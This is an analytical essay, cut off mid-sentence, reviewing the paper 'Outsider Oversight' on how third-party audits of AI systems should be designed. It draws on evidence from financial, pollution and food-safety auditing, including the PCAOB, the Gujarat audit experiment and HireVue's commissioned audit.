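# "Outsider Oversight": Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho on third-party AI audits and the lessons of financial auditing

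## What the paper proposes and how it classifies audits

An AI audit evaluates an AI system against stated expectations of how it should behave, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own claims. Much of the early interest in such audits came from the work of outsiders. The 2018 Gender Shades study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition tools, and journalists and civil rights groups reported similar problems in advertising, tenant screening and criminal justice. Lawmakers began to write audits into bills, and a small industry began to sell them, but nobody had settled who should carry out an audit, who should pay for it, or what should happen afterwards.

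Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) took up those questions in *Outsider Oversight*, which appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has audited facial recognition systems herself. Her co-authors Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho were at Stanford. The paper argues that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account. An audit's usefulness depends on the institutions around it, and fields such as finance, medicine and food safety have long experience of building those institutions, both well and badly.

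A year earlier, in *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Raji had called for three practical measures: a national incident reporting system to show which AI systems most need an audit, an independent oversight board to certify auditors and set their standards, and a duty on companies to give certified auditors access to data through a regulator. She thought the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could run much of this because it already had legal powers of access that it might share. The 2022 paper includes all three measures but not the plan for the Commission. Its four authors deliberately leave open whether reform should come through legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation.

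Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho criticized existing policy for relying on internal audits, which the company commissions, pays for and controls. They put the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act and several state and city proposals in this group. An in-house team, they argue, tends to look at what worries regulators and customers. A maker of policing software, for example, considers the police who use it before the people who live where they patrol. Management can also suppress the team's findings, and the paper cites reports that Facebook did this with its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

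Raji and colleagues argue that environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, in which companies hire outside firms to check their social and environmental claims, is a poor model for AI audits. They say its standards are so loose that a company can buy a certificate without changing much. Others saw it as a model to copy, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested in 2021 that watchdogs of this kind might work better than regulation.

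### Who counts as a third party

The paper sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the company or body whose system or accounts the auditor examines. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty, such as a customer, does the audit or hires someone to do it. A public agency that checks a facial recognition product for bias as part of buying it would be an example. In a third-party audit, a nominally independent body is engaged to do the audit, usually to standards fixed in advance.

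The paper gives two very different examples of third-party audits. In one, Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to carry out a human rights assessment of its entry into Myanmar. In the other, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. Facebook chose its assessor, but the tool's manufacturer does not choose the FDA.

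A separate distinction, between internal and external oversight, captures some of that difference. Internal oversight comes from people with a direct employment or contractual relationship with the auditee, and external oversight from people with neither. A consultancy that a company hires to audit its software can therefore be a third-party auditor without being external, because the company is its client. Journalists and academics who test a product from outside are external, but Raji and colleagues note that their work is "not conventionally considered audits per se". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) follows them on this point and counts an evaluation as an audit only if it involves formal access to the system.

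The paper is slightly inconsistent here. It discusses one hired consultancy under the conflicts of interest of "first or second party audits", and later mentions the same consultancy among "third parties who are contracted to conduct an audit".

Other publications use these terms differently enough to change the meaning of a rule. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired firm "external" and keep "third-party" for auditors whom the company has not hired, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, also call hired firms "external" and use "third-party" for auditors who work without the company's knowledge or approval. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) puts hired consultancies in the second-party group. Raji's own 2021 proposal used "third-party" for auditors with no contractual relationship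 to the company, whom the 2022 paper calls external.

So a statute that demands a "third-party audit" may require an auditor with no ties to the company, or may permit one on its payroll. Claims to have passed an audit of any type are also difficult to verify, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and colleagues, 2022), which catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or near the field. *Outsider Oversight* proposes looking at how an audit is arranged instead of relying on the label "third-party".

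### Five design questions and thirteen schemes

The paper groups those arrangements under five headings, which amount to five questions about any audit scheme:

1. Target and scope: which systems face an audit, what triggers it, and what criteria does the auditor apply?
2. Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor, and how long may the same auditor stay?
3. Privileges: what may the auditor see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation?
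4. Professional standards: what qualifications must an auditor have, and what rules govern the method?
5. Action after the audit: what must the auditor, the auditee or a regulator do with the findings, and who may read them?

The paper advises auditors to keep the scope narrow and start from existing law. For example, an auditor can try to determine whether an advertising platform violates the disparate treatment provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, while a question like "Is there bias?" offers little guidance.

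Raji and colleagues then apply the headings to thirteen US schemes, of which two are first-party, one is second-party and ten are third-party. The table below gives the most relevant columns. A dash marks a cell they left blank.

| Scheme | Type | Trigger | Who chooses and pays | Accreditation | Rotation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software quality | First-party | Elective | Auditee | – | – | – |
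| Environmental self-audit | First-party | Elective | Auditee | – | – | Yes |
| Confectionery suppliers | Second-party | Elective | Auditee | – | – | – |
| Telecoms products after sale | Third-party | Random | Auditee | Yes | – | – |
| Medical device makers | Third-party | Risk | Auditee | Yes | – | – |
| Children's products | Third-party | Universal | Auditee | Yes | – | – |
| Organic labelling | Third-party | Universal | Auditee | Yes | – | – |
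| Financial statements | Third-party | Universal | Auditee | Yes | Yes | – |
| California greenhouse gas reports | Third-party | Universal | Auditee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation whistleblower reports | Third-party | Complaint | Regulator | – | – | – |
| Clinical trials | Third-party | Complaint | Regulator | – | – | – |
| Drugs after approval | Third-party | Risk or complaint | Regulator | – | – | Yes |
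| Nursing homes | Third-party | Universal | Regulator | – | – | Yes |

In six of the ten third-party schemes, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, and all six require accreditation, meaning that a recognised body must first vouch for the auditor. In the other four, the regulator chooses and pays the auditors, who are public officials, and no accreditation rule applies. The table can't show whether accreditation makes up for letting companies pick their own auditors, because it records only which features occur together in thirteen hand-picked schemes, not how well any of them works.

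Nearly all the schemes have specific rules for what the auditor checks, and all of them give the auditor some way to see otherwise confidential material, whether by visiting a site, reading records or testing a product in a laboratory. Outsiders who examine AI systems usually have neither such rules nor such access.

A few entries in the table need care. One column records whether an audit's contents must be public "in some form". The cell for financial statements is blank, yet the authors explain in the text that anyone can read company audit reports in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database. They may have meant the detailed work behind the auditor's opinion, but they don't say so, and the blank cell is not good evidence that financial audits are secret. The confectionery row is also odd. It shows the auditee choosing and paying the auditor, but the paper defines a second-party audit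 as one conducted by the other party to the contract. Draft guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, likewise describes second-party audits as those that organisations conduct on their external providers. The appendix also swaps the descriptions of the telecoms and drug schemes.

### HireVue's commissioned audit

The paper's most useful warning is that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and faces few obligations afterwards. The paper's recurring example is HireVue, a US company that sells software for video interviews and candidate assessment. In 2020 HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, to audit one of its products. HireVue attributed the work to "third party auditors"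 in its *Industry leadership* announcement, which is a fair description by the paper's definitions, although ORCAA was not external.

The audit was voluntary and narrow. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), it covered ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and psychometric games, then ranked the candidates. The top group went on to an in-person interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit", that it left out the assessments HireVue builds for individual clients, and that the case was not necessarily representative of the business. HireVue (2021) called it "a representative use case" in its press release.

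Accounts differ on who set those limits. Raji and colleagues state that HireVue controlled the scope. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company was open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. ORCAA wrote in its report that it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case, which suggests that they decided jointly.

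The auditor's independence is less debatable. HireVue chose and hired the auditor, and when it announced the results, it said the two would keep working together.

ORCAA had access because HireVue agreed to it. It read company documents and interviewed staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It did not examine code or training data, although Zuloaga said HireVue had put no limits on access. O'Neil would not comment. According to the report, HireVue tests for bias by dividing the pass rate of the lowest-passing group by that of the highest. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, and US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But HireVue already had these checks in place before the audit, and ORCAA does not describe rerunning them.

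ORCAA had no professional standard for an adequate audit, so it used its own method, a grid of stakeholder groups and their concerns. No rule governed what happened next, either. ORCAA accepted HireVue's account of its progress on fixes without checking it. HireVue released the report itself, and readers had to sign a legal agreement to open it, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The press release quoted the finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" but included none of ORCAA's caveats.

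The audit may have functioned as a first-party one, because an in-house team could have read the same documents and would also have had no power to make HireVue act. This holds even if Zuloaga's account is right. HireVue may have cooperated fully, but the arrangement depended on its doing so. The comparison with a first-party audit remains uncertain, because the audit did help uncover a problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they held too little content, and analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnicity. Very short answers were a main cause. HireVue began to score those by algorithm, and ORCAA reports that the gap closed.

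### Incident reporting

HireVue volunteered to be audited. To help regulators choose what to audit at companies that don't volunteer, *Outsider Oversight* suggests a national system through which anyone could file a complaint about an algorithm. Regulators would look for algorithms that draw repeated complaints, then encourage auditors to examine them by offering contracts or bounties for finding faults. The proposal is modelled on the FDA's database of adverse events, to which patients and doctors report suspected harm from drugs. There is some evidence that complaints are informative, since in one study of nursing homes they predicted how the homes did at later inspections.

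The known weakness of complaint data is that people do not complain at equal rates. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report street problems to city hotlines. Research on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has found similar biases, but an early analysis there found, if anything, more complaints from minority neighbourhoods. A regulator can't apply one standard correction, so it would have to measure who complains in each setting. Raji and colleagues also want it to seek out minority views.

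A more basic difficulty with AI is that people often do not know that an algorithm made the decision. The paper notes that third-party reporting works best when the third parties have good information, as employers and banks do when they report income to the tax authority. A rejected job applicant has no comparable information. The authors therefore also want public disclosure of which algorithms are in use, though they warn that notices can become so common that people ignore them, as happened with cookie pop-ups in Europe.

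### Limits the authors state

The authors call their evidence "necessarily selective and incomplete" because it comes from so many fields, and for practical reasons they limit it mainly to the United States. They also group government inspections with private audits, arguing that both look for the same faults. They want companies to keep internal audits but not rely on them alone.

The paper reviews the evidence on each feature separately, which is its most important limit for anyone designing an audit scheme. The authors acknowledge that the features may interact, and that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent. If so, a law that gave auditors access to AI systems but still let the auditee choose and pay them might achieve very little.

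## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor: lessons from financial auditing

Public companies in the United States choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. Raji and colleagues repeat the usual explanation that Andersen feared losing a very lucrative client and so went along with accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. After Enron went bankrupt, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the other services an audit firm may sell to a company it audits and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

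The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. It registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines those that break the rules. It inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. The inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

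Raji and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, an audit oversight board whose features all have counterparts in finance. The board would sit inside a public agency or stand alone as a public-interest institution. It would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could also require auditor rotation, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to auditees.

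"Outsider Oversight" also recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. Financial auditing has no counterpart to this, because Sarbanes-Oxley left companies choosing and paying their auditors. The paper cites the PCAOB's experience in the same paragraph where it recommends both this change and a supervisor for auditors, so a reader could easily think that experience supports both. It supports only the supervisor, and the case for changing who pays needs other evidence.

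### Payment: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator.

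The old system had strict rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant (the most common type in the sample) cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take the measurements at all.

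The sample was 473 plants, of which 233 were randomly placed under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly double the going rate.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
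4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

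The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

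Raji and colleagues overstate the experiment's findings in citing it as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common pool pays for them. They also describe the money as government-distributed, though the researchers had raised it for the study. The experiment changed the source of the money together with how auditors were chosen, the size of the fee and the amount of checking, and Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Plants can still shop for a lenient auditor if a central pool pays but they make the choice, and auditors can pocket a fee increase if nobody checks their work.

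The evidence on individual parts of the package is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old rules. Both results concern checks on the auditor's work, and neither isolates the effect of who paid the auditor.

A legislator who copies only the central fund would therefore be relying on something the experiment never tested. The old Gujarat system already had certified auditors and compulsory rotation, as US financial auditing does in the paper's table of thirteen schemes. It had very little inspection of the auditors, however, and it still produced unreliable reports.

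Copying the whole package for AI would be difficult because a backcheck needs something that a second team can measure again. In Gujarat, the typical backcheck took place ten days after the audit. A second team could repeat an auditor's bias test on a hiring model if the company preserves the model version and the test data. It would be much harder to check a judgement about which stakeholder concerns matter most, like the ones in ORCAA's audit of HireVue. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though nearly all of those benefits depend on the value of cleaner air and water.

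### Other services and rotation

The evidence on whether consulting fees harm audits is more mixed than the Enron story suggests. Research had mostly found that an auditor's current income from other services did not make its audits worse. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality*, looked at future income instead. They studied clients that, in the years before Sarbanes-Oxley, bought few other services from their auditor in one year and more in the next. The first year's accounts showed more signs of earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make results look better. The effect was strongest at companies with the most to gain from managing earnings.

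They attribute this to audit firms rewarding partners for growing revenue, which made the prospect of new business more tempting than business already won. Other results are mixed. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, found no link on average between total fees for non-audit services and audit quality. More recent research, covered in Accounting Today's *Audit firms goof more after lowering fees and providing non-audit services*, found more misstatements by clients when audit offices facing pressure on audit fees focused on selling non-audit services.

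If Causholli and colleagues are right, a ban on consulting during an audit is too narrow, and an AI scheme would also need a waiting period after the audit. A rule limited to current fees would not have covered HireVue's further work with ORCAA, though that work may have been proper.

Rotation is meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with their clients. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over after five years (the old limit was seven) and to stay away from that client for another five. The audit firm can stay, because Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of firms, although three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it.

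Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, tested the five-year rule with confidential PCAOB data on clients of the six largest US audit firms from 2008 to 2014. They found that, on average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed with a client, and they found little sign that a new partner's fresh perspective improved it. Their 2017 working paper covers 3,333 clients and more than 17,900 client-years. Its tests could have detected a yearly change of less than 0.1% of a client's assets in accruals, the accounting estimates most open to manipulation.

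Companies did announce more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived, which Raji and colleagues read as a possible benefit of fresh eyes. But new misstatements were no less common in those years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). The same article describes a second study, of 171 partner changes, which found no improvement after rotation and some evidence of more misstatements.

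These findings don't show that rotation is useless, because every partner in the data was working under the five-year limit and the study has no evidence on longer tenures. Gipper and colleagues suggest that the limit may be short enough to prevent problems, or that other features of the US system prevent them. Raji and colleagues cite less reassuring evidence from outside financial auditing. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

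The drawback of rotation is lost expertise. In the PCAOB data, audit hours rose and fees fell after a new partner took over, and some new partners shadowed their predecessors beforehand. Changing the whole firm was more disruptive, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with a new firm's first audit. Bell and colleagues likewise found that first-year audits were worse, and that SEC-registered companies were most likely to get a high-quality audit when they had kept the same audit firm for a very long time.

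AI auditors would face the same trade-off. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor might need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. Rotating the lead auditor while keeping the firm would preserve much of that knowledge, but a small consultancy may have only one person who can lead an audit.

### Inspecting the auditors

The case for a supervisor depends mainly on whether inspection makes audits better. This is hard to study inside the United States, where every auditor of a listed company is subject to inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors abroad instead. Many foreign companies list their shares in the US, and the PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but some governments don't let the inspectors in.

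Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive, more often than auditors it could not inspect. They also reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients managed earnings less. The two groups of auditors had looked similar before PCAOB inspections began, and the gap appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator. The result is still a correlation, since governments that exclude inspectors may differ from others in ways that came to matter later.

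Inspection may also change who stays in the market. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left after Sarbanes-Oxley. They were worse than those that stayed, and their replacements were more likely to issue going-concern opinions. The comparison is slightly circular, because failure to follow PCAOB rules was one of the measures of a poor auditor. The Act also changed many other things at the same time. AI auditing is a small field, and Raji and colleagues want public interest groups and journalists to be able to join it. Strict supervision could drive them out along with the bad auditors.

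Critics have long complained that supervision teaches auditors to tick boxes. Raji and colleagues cite research in which overly detailed standards encourage a "compliance mentality", where auditors stop developing their own skills and cope badly with unusual cases. That research is about standards, but inspectors test auditors against standards, so the same worry applies to inspections. A 2014 dissertation, *Effects of risk-based inspections on auditor behavior*, found that when inspectors concentrated on risky clients, auditors worked harder overall but made worse decisions about the less risky ones.

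Lamoreaux's results are the best evidence that inspected auditors do more than fill in forms. Auditors who were only filling in forms would have no obvious reason to issue more warnings about clients' survival. Fear of the inspectors could produce extra warnings without better judgement, but it is a less likely explanation for the drop in earnings management. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) found in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that investors responded more strongly to earnings news once public oversight had begun, which suggests that they noticed a difference too.

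On balance, the evidence favours inspecting auditors, though they may neglect the cases that inspectors rarely look at. To guard against this, an AI board could choose part of its sample at random, as the Gujarat backchecks did.

### Disclosure and its costs

PCAOB inspection reports have a public part about individual audits and a second part about weaknesses in the firm's general quality control. The PCAOB publishes the second part only if the firm fails to fix the weaknesses within 12 months. In March 2026, it released more of an old inspection report because the firm had not satisfied the board in time. Raji and colleagues describe the rule as covering deficiencies in general, but the grace period doesn't apply to problems in individual audits.

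"Outsider Oversight" proposes a registry of AI audits, based on this rule and on the FDA's practice of publishing only a summary of its device reviews. Every audit would end in a report that goes into a database. The public, or people who pass a vetting process, could read a summary, and regulators might see more. A company could no longer hide an unwelcome audit or make readers sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report, as HireVue did. Over time, standard-setters could also use the registry to see which faults keep recurring.

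The FDA is a closer model for the registry than the 12-month rule is. That rule protects an audit firm from its supervisor's criticism, whereas the registry would publish an auditor's findings about an auditee. Raji and colleagues don't specify whether an AI company would get time to fix a fault before the summary appeared. Such a period might make companies more cooperative, but a faulty hiring tool would keep rejecting applicants for months without their knowing about the fault.

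To show that disclosure is costly, the paper reports that public companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with Sarbanes-Oxley's financial reporting requirements. The figure comes from a 2008 study of one provision, Section 404. This section requires managers and independent auditors to evaluate a company's internal financial controls every year, as RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* explains. The $2.2 million is therefore mostly the cost of examining controls. It is a poor guide to the cost of a registry, which would publish summaries of completed audits, and it doesn't measure the PCAOB's own costs.

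This evidence is more relevant to the cost of a broad compulsory audit, especially for small companies. RAND found qualified support for the view that the Act hurt small firms, at least at first. Raji and colleagues raise the same concern about start-ups facing a loosely defined "ethics audit", which is another reason they recommend a narrow scope.

### The PCAOB's record since the paper

The PCAOB has become a more complicated example since the paper appeared in 2022. The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte, one of the "Big Four" firms along with EY, KPMG and PwC.

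For the Big Four, the rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It reached 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in the 2025 inspections, whose results were published in August 2026. The next two firms had far higher rates, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for 2024, down from 46%.

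The drop to 8% came during a political fight over the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required a large reduction in staff, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). A new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. The PCAOB is still legally required to inspect firms and publish reports. Inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, and Logothetis wants to add a permanent inspection programme for brokerage auditors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

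The CLS Blue Sky Blog article suggests that the fall in the Big Four's rate probably owes more to lenient supervision than to better audits. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and the article puts the odds that the year's fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Firms can dispute draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC for a review, all in private. The four reports are dated from May to July 2026, whereas the previous year's all shared one date. The article suggests that the board removed some findings after firms objected, but describes this as speculation.

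The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, treats the lower rates as a sign of real progress. The rates could also have fallen because the inspectors picked different audits. DeFond and Lennox point out in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* that the PCAOB doesn't choose audits at random. Outsiders can't determine why the rates fell, because Sarbanes-Oxley keeps the inspection process confidential.

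Raji and colleagues discuss at length how to keep auditors independent of auditees, but not how to keep the oversight board independent of the government or the audit firms. That is a serious omission given the events of 2025 and 2026, when the SEC changed the PCAOB's leadership and resources without any change in the law. The public can't tell how this affected inspections. An AI board could make such effects easier to see by inspecting a fixed random share of audits every year, so that its rates stayed comparable, and by publishing its reasons whenever it dropped a finding its inspectors had proposed.

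## Who may audit, what they may see and how they are protected

An oversight board can supervise auditors only after someone has decided who qualifies as one. "Outsider Oversight" makes several proposals about this in separate places, and together they form a sequence. First, a professional body accredits the auditor. Someone, perhaps the audit oversight board, then vets the auditor and provides controlled access to the AI system, limited to what the audit needs. An auditor who sells the auditee's information to a competitor, uses the data for another purpose or ignores the security rules can lose the credential, and presumably the access too. If auditors value the credential, this gives companies some reason to let outsiders test their products.

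### Accreditation or a licence

A non-governmental body usually grants accreditation, while the state issues licences. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation, partly because they expect demand for AI audits to grow and research suggests that licensing reduces the supply of a service. They add that accreditation still leaves room for a regulator, and that government agencies lack the capacity to inspect AI systems themselves. Limited capacity is a weak argument against licensing, since a state that licensed private auditors would not have to do the audits itself.

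The main evidence for training and common standards comes from food safety. In a 2017 study by Daniel Ho, one of the paper's authors, inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. In a study of supply chains, better-trained audit teams found significantly more violations.

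The evidence on licensing is less encouraging. Several studies found that changing the licensing rules for certified public accountants had no meaningful effect on the quality of the accountants. Stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes, and the results for teachers are mixed.

None of this research compares accreditation with licensing. The food safety trial tested training and peer review, which a licence could also require. The accountancy studies tested licensing rules, and an accreditation body that copied those rules might achieve just as little. A credential's requirements probably matter more than its issuer. An accreditation body for AI could learn from the trial by regularly giving two auditors the same system and comparing their findings.

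The distinction between accreditation and licensing is also less clear in practice. In California, a verifier accredited by a state agency must check companies' greenhouse gas reports, so the accreditation is effectively a licence. If a law allowed only accredited auditors to carry out compulsory AI audits, accreditation could restrict the supply of auditors just as licensing does. It could still be worthwhile if it depended on auditors' performance. The FDA, for instance, may withdraw a food auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness.

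### What an AI auditor checks against

Financial auditors rely on auditing standards, which govern how they work, and accounting principles, which govern how companies prepare their accounts. An auditor can therefore tell a company that it has recorded a sale wrongly and point to the rule it broke.

AI auditors have little of either. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Raji and colleagues, surveyed 152 people in or near the field. Of these, 56 had taken part in an AI audit and 90 were in the United States. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. "There are literally no standards," said the head of internal audit at a social media company.

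The harder problem is that AI auditing has nothing like accounting principles. Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, pointed out in an interview for the study that a system can't be fair by every statistical measure at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Suppose two accredited auditors examine the same hiring tool. One compares the share of men and women who pass, and the other compares how often the tool rejects men and women who would have done the job well. They could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Training would not settle the disagreement, because the auditors would have no common standard like the health code the food inspectors applied.

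Auditing against an existing law, such as the Fair Housing Act, is a partial answer. Legislators have already set the expectation, and a court can resolve disputes about it. But such an audit covers only the harms and groups that the law does. Age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of the surveyed auditors considered. Alex Vaughan of pymetrics, a hiring software company, said its clients had no legal duty to assess effects on very small groups. Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, worried that correcting for combinations such as race and sex together might break discrimination law.

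In the survey, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define AI audits more fully, while 53% preferred that it only provide standards and guidelines. Cathy O'Neil feared too narrow a definition, and Liz O'Sullivan of the audit firm Parity feared that a loose requirement would attract disingenuous businesses. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that supports firm rules: Belgian financial audits had fewer errors after a move to more rule-based standards. They also expect audits to help produce standards over time, as the Gender Shades study helped produce an engineering standard on facial analysis.

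Accreditation would therefore have to start before the standards were ready. Until they were, an accreditation body could vouch for an auditor's competence and conduct, but a company or regulator could not assume that another accredited auditor would reach the same result.

### Journalists, law firms and public interest groups

Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. They criticise the EU's Digital Services Act for reserving access for academics, who are too few for the task and may favour new questions over those that matter most to affected communities.

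Outsiders have a strong record of finding problems. The news organisation ProPublica showed that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition systems for years without measuring demographic differences. Raji and colleagues report that it began measuring them after Gender Shades and found that some systems confused Asian and African American faces up to 100 times as often as white men's faces. *Addressing the regulatory gap* also treats audits by researchers and civil society as vital to oversight in the EU.

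This record is good evidence for letting outsiders test AI systems, but weaker evidence for giving them credentials and confidential access, because they did this work without either. Confidential access would also create new conflicts of interest. A law firm may represent people who are suing the auditee, and a journalist may find an unrelated story in the data. "Outsider Oversight" proposes penalties for using the data for anything other than the audit, but it doesn't explain how that rule would apply to people whose job is to litigate or publish.

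A common objection is that credentials would shut these groups out. When asked to rank 13 regulatory options, 75 of the survey's respondents put accreditation last. That shows low priority more than opposition, and most respondents were not auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or exclude independent researchers, journalists and community groups, but still recommends considering it. The worry about exclusion is reasonable. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the field as driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. If large audit firms write the entry rules, a small charity may struggle to meet them.

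Making it easy to become an auditor carries the opposite risk. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that capable AI auditors are scarce and that audit quality could fall without clear regulation. Vehicle inspections show how this can happen, since car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones.

That pressure affects auditors who need auditees as customers, but not a newspaper that tests a product on its own initiative. A scheme could therefore require credentials only for compulsory audits and confidential access, and let anyone test products from outside. It could also accept a record of published audits in place of formal qualifications. In the survey, every auditor whom more than one respondent named as one of the best in the field had published at least one audit.

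### Mediated access

Raji and colleagues call the lack of access to data and algorithmic systems "the most significant vulnerability" in AI auditing. In the survey, 58% of hired auditors and 50% of those with no contract lacked the data or technical access they needed, while no in-house auditors did. The groups were small, with at most 16 hired auditors and 11 without a contract, but the figures suggest that being hired doesn't guarantee access.

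Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of the work as their biggest barriers. Of 43 auditors, 65% lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix what they found, while 35% lacked access to technical inputs.

Companies often refuse access on the ground that it would expose trade secrets. The paper replies that auditors in other fields get such access, and that an auditor can test a system without taking possession of it. Its model for this mediated access is NIST's face recognition test, which works roughly as follows:

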